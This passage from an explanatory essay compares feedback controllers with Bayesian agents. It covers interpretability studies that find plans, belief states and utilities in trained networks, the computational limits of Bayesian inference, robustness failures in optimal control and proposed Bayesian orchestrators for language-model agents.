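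An agent with a single reward function is at the other extreme. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer learns about an unknown environment when told which policy is optimal there. For n states and m actions, the observer learns n log₂ m bits. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while the full transition function consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. Success at one task therefore requires some information about the world, but much less than a complete model.

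### A model without beliefs or utilities

The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that if a model-free learner becomes general, its policy will contain the information in a world model. They describe the result as showing that there is "no model-free path to general agents", but the theorem doesn't rule out a model-free learner becoming general. Rewarding good behaviour might still be the easiest way to make a learner acquire the information in a model.

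As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem also does not show that the agent has a separate model or uses one to plan. An agent could look up every action in a table, as Ngo's Blockhead does, and an engineer could still extract the door's probability from its choices.

This is still a much better reason to speak of an implicit model than there was for the doorstop. If the door's probability changed enough, a robot competent in the new building would have to flip at a different k. The engineer could also use the extracted probabilities to plan for goals she never gave the robot.

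However, an extracted transition function is only part of a Bayesian agent. The environment in the theorem never changes, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to learn anything after training. If somebody oils the door and it begins to open 95 per cent of the time, the robot may keep choosing as if it opened 70 per cent of the time.

The theorem doesn't produce a utility function either, because the goals are given to the agent, which either achieves them or fails. A robot could succeed at every delivery and every repair even if its policy didn't determine how many late parcels would justify breaking down a door.

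## What trained systems have been found to contain

The theorem that general policies determine a model is about a machine's choices, so it does not show how the machine makes them. Researchers have looked inside trained networks for models, plans, beliefs and utilities that no programmer put there, with mixed results.

### Probing and intervention

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Nobody labels what these numbers represent, so to find out whether they encode some fact, such as whether a window is open, a researcher runs the network on many examples and records the activations along with the right answer. She then fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the answer.

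Suppose two activations are 0.9 and 0.2 when the window is open, and 0.3 and 0.6 when it is shut. A probe that subtracts the second from the first gives 0.7 when the window is open and −0.3 when it is shut, so the sign shows whether the window is open. If this also works on mornings that the researcher didn't use to fit the probe, the activations carry information about the window.

However, the network may not use that information. To test whether it does, the researcher can change the activations on a morning when the window is open. She lowers the first by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, so that the probe reads −0.3. If the network then runs the heater as it does when the window is shut, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the rest of the network uses those activations. They are then an explicit representation, even though training produced it.

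A probe can also mislead by computing the answer itself. If the network's inputs include the thermometer readings, a probe might work out the state of the window from readings that the network merely passes along. Researchers therefore compare the probe with one trained on the raw inputs, or train a probe on shuffled answers and check that it fails.

The board game Othello became a standard test case for these methods. Researchers trained networks on lists of moves, without showing them a board, and then looked for the board in the networks' activations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the results depended on whether the probes classified pieces as black or white or took account of whose turn it was. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher described a fact differently from the way the network encodes it.

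### Plans in a model-free agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both methods on an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player must push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from reward over 250 million moves, and its designers gave it no component for predicting what a move would do. Each of its network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them three times before each move.

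The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of facts about single squares. For each square, they asked whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They also asked whether the agent would step onto it, and from which side. Linear probes given only the 32 numbers for that square predicted the answers far better than probes given the board itself.

The probes' predictions, when drawn on the board, usually form connected arrows that lead from boxes to targets. The arrows appear over several updates, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, they first mark a route that turns out to be blocked and then change to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions improved over the 15 extra updates. During training, this extra time began to help the agent solve more puzzles at about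 the stage when the probes began to work well.

For the interventions, the researchers made puzzles with a short and a long solution. The agent normally takes the short one. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that the agent then solved by the long route, compared with the result of adding random patterns of similar size:

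| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe pattern | Random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 34 | 56 | 32 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 73 | 31 |
| 3 | 99 | 28 | 81 | 4 |

The random patterns did not work as well as the probes' patterns, which suggests that the arrows were more than a by-product. The researchers specified only the start of the long route, but in their examples the arrows for the rest of it appeared too. This would be hard to explain if the agent had memorised a response to each board.

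The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mostly from selected examples of arrows changing. The researchers also made only 25 puzzles of each kind, then rotated and reflected them to get the rest. They found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

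This agent also satisfies Kennaway's definition of a model, which requires internal signals to relate to each other as the corresponding things outside do. The numbers for neighbouring squares are next to each other in the network, and arrows that meet there correspond to consecutive pushes on the board. His statement that controllers model nothing and predict nothing is true of the thermostat, but not of everything that learns from reward.

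### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Vafa and colleagues provide the best-known evidence on the other side. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so a perfect prediction has an R² of 1.)

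They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that had found this law while learning to predict orbits should need few examples. But this network's force predictions were poor even for our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they repeated the procedure with a predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

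*From Kepler to Newton* gives part of the explanation. Newton's mechanics predicts a planet's next position from its last two:

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

To continue an orbit from only two positions, a network has to work out the acceleration due to gravity. If it sees a long stretch of the orbit, it can fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and follow the curve without calculating any force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that, in a simplified version of the experiment, the network's activations encoded Newtonian forces when the context was two positions and the geometry of an ellipse when the context was long. So a network can predict orbits with a different kind of model from the one the researchers were looking for.

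Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks to predict the labels from a few examples. If a network learns in terms of boards, it should give the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer first trained on 20 million games scored 0.70, about the same as the 0.71 scored by one without that training. The games did help a simple recurrent network, which reads the moves one at a time and updates a memory. Its score rose from 0.23 to 0.63.

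A network trained to predict moves was then trained to draw the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the boards it drew still had the correct set of legal moves. The network had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task. This test measures how a network learns something new, so it doesn't rule out that the network uses a fuller board while predicting moves. But it does show that good predictions aren't sufficient evidence of a complete model.

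Both kinds of evidence fit the rule that training on results produces the information good results require. The Sokoban agent has to avoid pushes it can't undo, so it benefits from looking ahead. The orbit network was never scored on forces, so it didn't need to learn them. The theorem about general agents allows for this gap, since it applies only to an agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals, and predicting the next position is a single goal. A trained network may therefore contain a real model of its surroundings, but finding out which model requires testing the network on the questions that matter.

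### Why training can produce Bayesian behaviour

The case for finding beliefs in trained networks starts with a mathematical argument. Suppose that a network sees a series of coin flips and has to give a probability for the next one. Each series uses a new coin, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Of all the series that begin with three heads and one tail in a given order, two thirds continue with heads. The network therefore gets the lowest average loss by answering 2/3, provided that the loss rewards honest probabilities. This is also what Bayes' theorem gives for a uniform prior:

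(heads + 1) / (flips + 2) = (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3

The mix of coins used in training supplies the prior, so nobody has to write it into the network. Training a network on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt to each new one is called meta-learning. Ortega, who proposed the Bayesian control rule, and his colleagues argued that any agent that fully optimises a meta-learning objective must behave as a Bayesian would.

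In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the argument on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks, in which the agent had to find out which of two levers paid better. They chose tasks for which they could calculate the best possible policy. The trained networks behaved in practically the same way as that policy, even when a series lasted 30 steps instead of the 20 used in training.

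They also compared the inside of each network with the inside of a Bayesian program. For the coin, the program needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails so far. The researchers looked for translations in both directions between the program's memory and the network's that would leave the outputs unchanged, and they found good ones for the trained networks. But when they compared only the memories, untrained networks often did about as well, probably because a random network with a memory retains traces of its past inputs. The stronger evidence is that the translated memories also led to the right outputs.

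These agents are Bayesian only with respect to the tasks they trained on. If the new coins are heavily biased, a network with fixed weights will still start from the old prior. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) adds that such agents treat unknown odds like known ones, unlike people who avoid the uncertain bets in Ellsberg's urn. It also changes the training to make agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity. Bayesian behaviour therefore depends on the training objective, which designers can change.

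### Belief states in transformers

A network that predicts text faces a similar problem, because the next word depends on things it can't observe directly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using artificial sources with a few hidden states. One of their illustrations is a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who has just seen "0, 1" knows that the random digit comes next, but after "1, 0" the observer can't tell which digit was the random one.

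In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a three in four chance of being 1 in the second. The belief state therefore contains more than the prediction for the next digit. If researchers can recover the whole belief state from a network's activations, they have found more than the prediction the network was trained to output.

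For one source with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear probe on the 64 activations in the last layer of a small transformer reproduced this pattern, even on inputs the researchers hadn't used to fit the probe. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. They also trained a network on a source with 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31 per cent for distances between next-digit predictions.

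*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this result to two sources that influence each other, like a controller and a room. A transformer trained on their joint output encoded a belief state for each source, with an R² of at least 0.992.

All these networks were trained on data from the artificial source itself. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six openly available language models trained on ordinary text. They gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 artificial sources, most of them designed for the study. While reading the sequence, the model had to work out how the source behaved. Linear probes recovered the belief states, and the best layer reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of model and source.

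Balcells and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief state with the pattern for a different history. The model's prediction moved towards the one the inserted belief implied. Inserting a random belief instead didn't move it towards that prediction.

These results warrant caution for several reasons. The researchers selected sources that the models could learn to predict, and one of the larger models typically did no better than a predictor that looks only at the last three to five letters. The probes also did surprisingly well on some sequences with no long-range structure. Since a belief state includes the prediction for the next letter, the interventions may have worked through that prediction alone. It is unknown whether the rest of the belief affects what the model predicts further ahead.

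It is even less certain how much of this carries over to ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that in the original experiments the hidden source determines the whole toy language, whereas no single source determines all of a real text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief states in a pretrained language model, with no artificial source. The search found several groups of activations with the right shape, but prediction and intervention both supported the belief-state interpretation for only one of them. A group can have the right shape merely because its members respond to different ranges of the same quantity.

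### Updating on a user's choices

To be useful, a belief has to guide decisions as well as predictions. Linlu Qiu and colleagues tested this with a simulated airline customer who had hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the customer wanted. The benchmark was a Bayesian assistant whose hypotheses were the possible sets of preferences.

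Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined three versions of a language model on this task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The original model agreed with the Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. A version trained on the customer's true choices agreed 69 per cent of the time, and one trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed 84 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the last version, because the score measures agreement with the assistant it was trained to imitate. But that version may also learn more, because nobody can know in the first round what the customer wants, and training on the true choice penalises a sensible guess whenever the customer happens to want something else.

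Probes recovered beliefs about the customer from both trained versions, though more accurately from the Bayes-trained one. The versions differed more clearly when the researchers inserted the typical activations for a customer who, for example, strongly prefers cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and not otherwise. The Bayes-trained version scored 0.77. The version trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance, so it seems to have encoded beliefs that it hardly used.

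Even in the Bayes-trained version, changing a single layer at a single word had no effect. To change the recommendation, the researchers had to alter eight layers over 33 tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that a model processes. In the highest layers, they could still read the belief with probes, but altering it no longer changed the recommendation. The belief is therefore spread through the network, unlike the 0.6 stored in the Bayesian agent with the heater.

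Tsvilodub and colleagues also calculated expected utilities themselves from the beliefs that the probes had recovered. For the Bayes-trained version, this raised agreement with the assistant from 84 to 86 per cent, so the model was already using its beliefs nearly as well as possible. For the other version, it raised agreement from 69 to 78 per cent. They conclude that Bayesian training makes a model as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker". The models were fairly small (7 to 9 billion parameters), so the original version's failure is weak evidence about the most capable systems of 2026.

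The evidence that trained systems contain beliefs is good for small networks with a known source of uncertainty, and suggestive for language models. It supports the Bayesian side in one respect, since something close to a belief state appears when a task rewards keeping track of what can't be seen. But the flight experiment shows that a network can train successfully without updating its beliefs well, and that it may encode a belief without acting on it.

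### Preferences that look like utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and co-workers looked for utilities by asking language models to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and averaged the answers. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is:

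P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of one half each, the model should choose the one with the higher mean 84 per cent of the time. If a single set of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, including some not used to fit them, the model's preferences are nearly coherent.

The larger models came close. Fewer than 1 per cent of their preferences among three outcomes went in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), whereas random answers would produce a circle a quarter of the time. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at about the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. Linear probes could recover the utilities from the activations. In answer to open questions, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60 per cent of the time.

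Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, chose as if one life in Japan were worth about ten in the United States, although its answers to direct questions might contradict this preference.

If a model always picks the option labelled "A", averaging its choices over both orders of the options makes it look indifferent, even though it isn't responding to the outcomes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found this pattern in a small open model choosing between short-term and long-term options. For horizons of one to five years, the model chose the same outcome in both orders at most 6 per cent of the time, but its average was close to an even split. Large models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, gave coherent answers 95 to 100 per cent of the time in that range, but the study attributes the Claude models' coherence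 to a rule of thumb that doesn't generalise.

Other replies question whether the values measured in models hold across wordings and settings. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found serious limitations in surveys of models' cultural values, which assume that the answers reflect the model and not the design of the survey. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short answers and in long ones. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the context in which a model was deployed changed which countries it preferred, so a utility function measured in one deployment may be a poor guide to what the model will do in another.

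The link between measured preferences and action is also doubtful. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between models' behaviour and the utilities fitted to their choices. It cites earlier work in which preferences predicted a model's refusals and its advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well it performed tasks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds that the gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose depends on how researchers ask.

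Newer models seem to have steadier preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studied how models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, choose among investments. It found that their choices depended on the economic content of the options and not on irrelevant features, which supports treating the models as agents with stable preferences. However, it is easier to choose coherently among investments, which are all measured in money, than between a parrot and a change in property law.

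The evidence therefore supports describing models as if they had utilities when they answer a given set of questions, but it doesn't establish that a model has a single utility function that it acts on across situations. To establish that, researchers would have to show that utilities measured in one setting predict what the model does in others, and that changing the model's internal representation of those utilities changes its behaviour accordingly.

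*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests that newer models are steadier partly because they increasingly calculate the expected value of each option. They tend to be more neutral towards risk when they can reason in writing before answering. A model that does this calculation explicitly follows the Bayesian method, but it takes the probabilities and payoffs from the question, so its consistent answers needn't come from a utility function of its own.

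## Where each method breaks down

Feedback and Bayesian calculation fail in different ways when time is short or an assumption is wrong. The Sokoban agent solved more puzzles when it had extra time before moving, which a car on a hill doesn't get.

### Late readings and slow calculations

Suppose the cruise control's speedometer shows the speed that the car had T seconds ago. On a level road, the error now follows

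de/dt = −kc·e(t − T)

Without the delay, the error decays at any positive gain. With it, the controller may still be adding throttle after the car has reached the set speed. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the step needed to find the limit, which is that a delay of T shifts a wave of frequency ω back by ωT. If the reading is a quarter of a cycle late, the controller pushes hardest just as the car passes the set speed, in the direction in which the speed is already changing. This keeps the swing going forever. It happens when ω equals kc, so the loop is stable only if

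kcT < π/2

With a delay of half a second, kc must stay below 3.14 per second. Each per cent of throttle adds 0.1 mph per second in this car, so the gain must stay below 31.4 per cent of throttle per mph. With the gain of 5 used earlier, the controller would remain stable for delays of up to 3.1 seconds.

A loop just inside the limit is hardly usable, because the speed swings for a long time before it settles. To avoid overshoot, kcT must be at most 1/e, or about 0.37, which limits the gain to 7.4. At that gain, the car settles 1.4 mph below the set speed on the hill that slows it by 1 mph every second. *Control Theory Tutorial* plots a similar trade-off for another simple process, in which raising the gain shortens the delay needed to make the loop unstable.

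Otto Smith found a way around the limit in 1957. His predictor takes the old reading and adds the change that the controller's own actions should have caused since then. It calculates this change with a built-in simulation, which Kennaway accepted as a model. If the reading from half a second ago is 48 mph and the throttle has been at 20 per cent since, the simulation adds 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1 mph, and the controller responds to an error of 1 mph instead of 2. If the simulation is exact, the delay no longer limits the gain.

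However, the simulation doesn't include the hill. Once the throttle has settled at 10 per cent, the predictor keeps adding 0.5 mph that the car never gains, so the car settles at 49.5 mph even with an integral term. The simulated delay also has to be close to the true delay. At a gain of 100, roughly three times the old limit, a loop with a simulated delay of 0.5 seconds becomes unstable if the true delay is more than about 0.65 seconds.

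A Bayesian agent can estimate the present state from old readings, but its calculations take time. A belief state over 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion entries, which a computer processing a billion entries per second can go through in about a second. With 100 facts, the same computer would need about 40 trillion years.

A Bayesian network avoids writing out the whole list. For each variable, it stores only the probabilities given the few variables that directly influence it. Drawing conclusions from the network can still be very hard, as Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also solve a huge class of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has found a fast method. ("Fast" here means that the time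 grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.)

The proof uses logic puzzles that ask whether any combination of yes-or-no answers meets a list of conditions. One can build a network in which each answer is a coin flip and a final variable is true exactly when all the conditions hold. The puzzle has a solution if and only if the final variable has a nonzero probability of being true. An estimate within a factor of two of that probability would also show whether a solution exists, so approximating doesn't help in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved this in 1993, but in 1997 they also found a fast randomised method for networks without extreme probabilities. Huggins concludes that the difficulty comes from variables that are almost deterministic.

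Choosing actions is harder still. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that a computer can find the best policy fast if the agent always knows the state, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete if part of the state is hidden. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that no fast algorithm can always get within a given fraction of the best policy unless P = NP or P = PSPACE, which most computer scientists doubt.

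Some versions of the planning problem are undecidable when the task has no fixed end, meaning that no program can solve every case. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) extends this to near-optimal policies for agents that discount later rewards. That seems too strong. If each step brings between 0 and 10 points and a point loses a tenth of its value with every step of waiting, everything from step 66 onwards is worth less than 0.1 points in total. A planner can ignore those steps and still come within 0.1 points of the best plan. Even so, the plan may be too big to compute, because with two possible observations at each step, there are about 74 billion billion sequences of 66 observations.

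These results all concern worst cases, and some problems with hidden states still have simple exact solutions, such as the one-line room controller and the growl counter. The results don't favour feedback either, because Lusena and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for policies that respond only to the current observation. A designer who wants the best such policy faces the same obstacle. Tuning a controller by hand avoids the obstacle because it doesn't guarantee a result close to the best.

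Shortcuts can lose what made the Bayesian method attractive. Lusena and colleagues describe one shortcut, which is to act as if the most probable state were certain. In the tiger problem, an agent using it would open a door immediately and lose 45 points on average. An agent using another shortcut, always taking the most informative action, would listen forever.

### Errors that cannot be undone

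A feedback controller acts only after an error appears, which is sometimes too late. A car doing 50 mph needs about 36 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second. If its controller brakes only when a wall is less than 10 metres away, the car will hit the wall at about 42 mph.

The designer can fix this by controlling a different variable, the steady deceleration needed to stop in time. This equals the square of the speed divided by twice the distance to the wall. A controller that brakes when it reaches 5 m/s² starts 50 metres from the wall. The controller needs only the current speed and distance, not a simulation, because the designer used knowledge of how cars brake to choose the variable.

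A designer can build in safeguards only against dangers they have foreseen, and learning from reward is a poor way to discover the rest. Suppose a delivery robot gains 1 point by taking a shortcut beside a staircase but loses 10,000 if it falls. The shortcut is worth taking only if the chance of a fall is below one in 10,000. Even after 30,000 such trips without a fall, the robot's owner could be only about 95 per cent confident that the chance is that low.

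A Bayesian agent can refuse the shortcut before anything has gone wrong, but its decision depends almost entirely on its prior. If it starts by treating every probability of falling between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it will avoid the staircase and learn nothing about it, but if its prior is equivalent to 100,000 earlier safe trips, it will take the shortcut on the first day. The designer can't tell from the calculation which prior is closer to the truth.

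### What the signals leave out

Some goals produce no error signal until it is too late to meet them. Suppose an office has to be at 20 °C by eight in the morning. At half past five it is at 15 °C, which is also the night setting, so the thermostat leaves the heater off. But the heater warms the office by 2 °C an hour, so it would have to start then to be on time. If the set point changes only at eight, the office will reach 20 °C at half past ten.

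A timer gets the room warm by eight on ordinary mornings, because the person who sets it allows for the warm-up time. On a colder morning, when the room warms by only 1.5 degrees an hour, the room will reach only 18.75 degrees by eight. Feedback can adjust the timer to start the heating earlier whenever the room warmed up late the day before, but the adjustment will always be based on the previous day's weather.

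Actions that only bring information fit even less well into a control loop, since they don't reduce the error. In the heater example, a falling reading raised the probability of an open window to 0.6, and heating was then worth 5.6 points. An agent that could look at the window first would get 8 points if it was open and 10 if it was shut, an average of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8. Looking is worth up to the difference, 3.2 points. After a steady reading, with the probability at 0.1, it is worth only 0.8. If looking subtracts 2 points, the agent should look after a fall but not after a steady reading.

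A designer could add that rule to a thermostat, and a reward-trained learner could discover it if looking was one of its actions. But if the penalty for looking rose to 4 points, only the Bayesian agent would stop looking straight away, as with the repaired latch.

The Bayesian agent fails differently, because it considers only the possibilities in its prior. Suppose the heater's fuse has blown, but the agent's only hypotheses are that the window is open or that it is shut. With the heater switched on, the agent gives the reading a 0.3 probability of falling again if the window is open and 0.01 if it is shut. Three more falls raise the odds that the window is open from 1.5:1 to about 40,000:1. The agent is now almost certain, wrongly, that the window is open, and it keeps the dead heater switched on.

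An ordinary thermostat would do the same, but the Bayesian agent could have done better with a prior that gave more weight to a blown fuse. If it had given a blown fuse a probability of one in a thousand, and a fall in temperature a probability of 0.9 in that case, ten falls would have made it 99 per cent sure that the fuse had blown. A cruise control can cope with a headwind or a trailer without a list of possible causes, as long as the engine is strong enough.

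A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is true. According to *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, the posterior then still settles, under fairly broad conditions, on the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Roughly, this is the hypothesis that gave the highest average log probability to what happened.

That hypothesis may be the wrong one to act on. Suppose one hypothesis always gives the more likely state of the window a probability of 99.99 per cent and is right on 90 per cent of mornings, while a rival always gives 60 per cent and is right on 80 per cent of mornings. The first is right more often, but its rare mistakes lower its score so much that after thirty mornings the odds are typically about 20,000 to 1 in favour of the rival. A machine that only needs to know whether the window is open would do better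 with the first. *Suboptimal behaviour* shows that a standard way of turning yes-or-no classifiers into probabilities can cause losses of this sort.

When every hypothesis in the model is wrong, the posterior sometimes doesn't settle on the closest one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives examples and notes that the conditions that guarantee convergence are generally stricter in this case.

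### An optimal controller with no safety margin

A designer never knows exactly how strongly a motor or heater will act. The gain margin is how far the actual strength can differ from the assumed strength before the loop becomes unstable. With a half-second delay and a gain of 5, the cruise control remains stable even if the engine is six times as strong as the designer assumed.

Linear-quadratic regulators that measure every variable also have a guaranteed margin, and stay stable at any strength from half the assumed value upwards. In the 1970s, control theorists wanted to know whether some guarantee survives when a Kalman filter has to estimate the variables, as in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem. John Doyle showed in 1978 that none does. His counterexample has only two variables:

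dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

The designer assumes that the actuator strength m is 1. The controller minimises q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and the disturbance w has σ times the intensity of the sensor noise v. Doyle found that the optimal control gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q) and the optimal filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ), and that the machine is unstable if m exceeds 1 + 1/(fd):

| q and σ | f and d | Extra actuator strength that brings instability |
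|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.6% |
| 60 | 10 | 1% |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.01% |

If m is exactly 1, each of these controllers has the lowest possible average cost. But the agent's prior assigns zero probability to any other value, so the filter treats the extra push from a stronger actuator as a random disturbance. A PID controller tuned by a common rule keeps the same machine stable as long as the actuator has at least a third of its assumed strength.

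Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design, not that all such controllers are fragile. He suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. His example is unusual because one disturbance hits both variables at once. If the disturbance instead enters only where the control does, with q at 1, and the designer sets up the filter as if the disturbance were a million times as intense as the sensor noise, the machine tolerates an actuator from about half to six times the assumed strength. However, the filter is then no longer optimal for the real noise.

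Engineers developed robust control largely in response to such problems. The designer states how far the real machine may differ from the model, then looks for a controller that works for every machine within that range. H-infinity control, for instance, limits the greatest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency instead of minimising an average cost.

This protection makes performance worse when the model is right. Suppose the cruise control, with its half-second delay, must avoid overshoot in cars whose engines are half to twice as strong as assumed. The strongest engine limits the gain to 3.7. On the hill, the car with the weakest engine then settles 5.4 mph below the set speed, compared with 1.4 mph if the designer could tune each car separately.

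### Combining the two

Many machines use feedback for fast corrections and slower calculations to set its target. A route planner might set a car's target speed to 30 mph for a bend and leave the cruise control to hold it. The planner can be slow because it only changes the target. If it worked the throttle itself and took two seconds to respond to each reading, the delay limit would keep its gain below 7.9.

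Model predictive control repeats the planning instead. The controller uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over the next several steps, within limits such as the heater's maximum power. It carries out only the first action, takes a new reading and plans again. In the cold office, it would start the heater at half past five. If the room had only reached 16.5 degrees an hour later, the new plan could switch on a second heater to cover the remaining 3.5 degrees by eight. Because each new reading corrects for errors in the model, this is also a form of feedback. But many proofs that such controllers are stable assume that the controller measures every variable. If an estimator has to supply some of them, engineers can't assume a safety margin, as Doyle's example shows.

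A network can also learn the model. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, trains on sequences of events predicted by its own model, and it collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from the same year, learned from internet video and a small amount of robot data. It was used to control robot arms that picked up and moved objects in laboratories that had supplied none of the robot data. The system planned towards a picture of the goal and replanned after each movement. Frequent replanning matters because a learned model's errors build up. If each predicted step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 50 steps of a 50-step prediction are right only about 60 per cent of the time.

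### A Bayesian layer above language models

Many language agents combine several models and tools with an orchestrator, a program that decides which of them to call next and when to stop. *Position: Agentic AI systems should be making Bayes-consistent decisions* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026; accepted at the ICML conference) argues that the language models needn't be Bayesian, but that the orchestrator's decisions should at least be consistent with Bayesian reasoning.

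One of their reasons is that a language model's uncertainty about the next word is a poor guide to whether a task is going well. A model can predict the start of its next line of code with high confidence while it is still unclear whether the program will work. They also cite tests in which language models' predictions broke rules that Bayesian updating must follow.

In their main example, several agents write, look up and check a piece of code. The orchestrator holds a probability r(y) for each outcome y, which is that the code passes all its tests or that it fails at least one. After a message z from agent i, it updates:

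new r(y) ∝ old r(y) × pᵢ(z | y)^αᵢ

Here pᵢ(z | y) is the probability of such a message given that outcome, and the orchestrator estimates this probability from past tasks. A low exponent αᵢ gives less weight to messages from an unreliable agent.

Suppose half of all code passes its tests, and a reviewing agent approves 90 per cent of the code that passes and 30 per cent of the code that fails. Releasing code is worth 10 points if it works and −40 if it doesn't. After one approval, the code has a 0.75 probability of working, so releasing it is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5 points on average, and the orchestrator should hold it back. Running the tests first is worth up to 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points, because the orchestrator would then release the code only if it passed.

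If a second reviewer also approves, and the orchestrator treats the two as independent, the probability rises to 0.9 and releasing the code appears to gain 5 points on average. But if both reviewers run on the same language model and always agree, the second approval adds no information, and releasing the code still loses 2.5 points on average. Setting both exponents to 0.5 gives the correct probability of 0.75, but it would undervalue approvals from independent reviewers, so somebody has to find out how correlated the reviewers' mistakes are.

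Papamarkou and colleagues offer arguments and design sketches but no experiments. They accept that reinforcement learning can produce good decisions without an explicit belief state, and that there is little evidence that prompts and hand-written workflows perform worse because they lack one. They expect the Bayesian layer to be most useful when tasks are long, mistakes have serious consequences and there are many tools to choose from.

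The flight-recommendation experiment gives their proposal some indirect support. Calculating expected utilities outside the language model helped the version trained on customers' choices but made little difference to the version trained to imitate the Bayesian assistant. An outer layer may therefore add little once the model inside it uses its own beliefs well.

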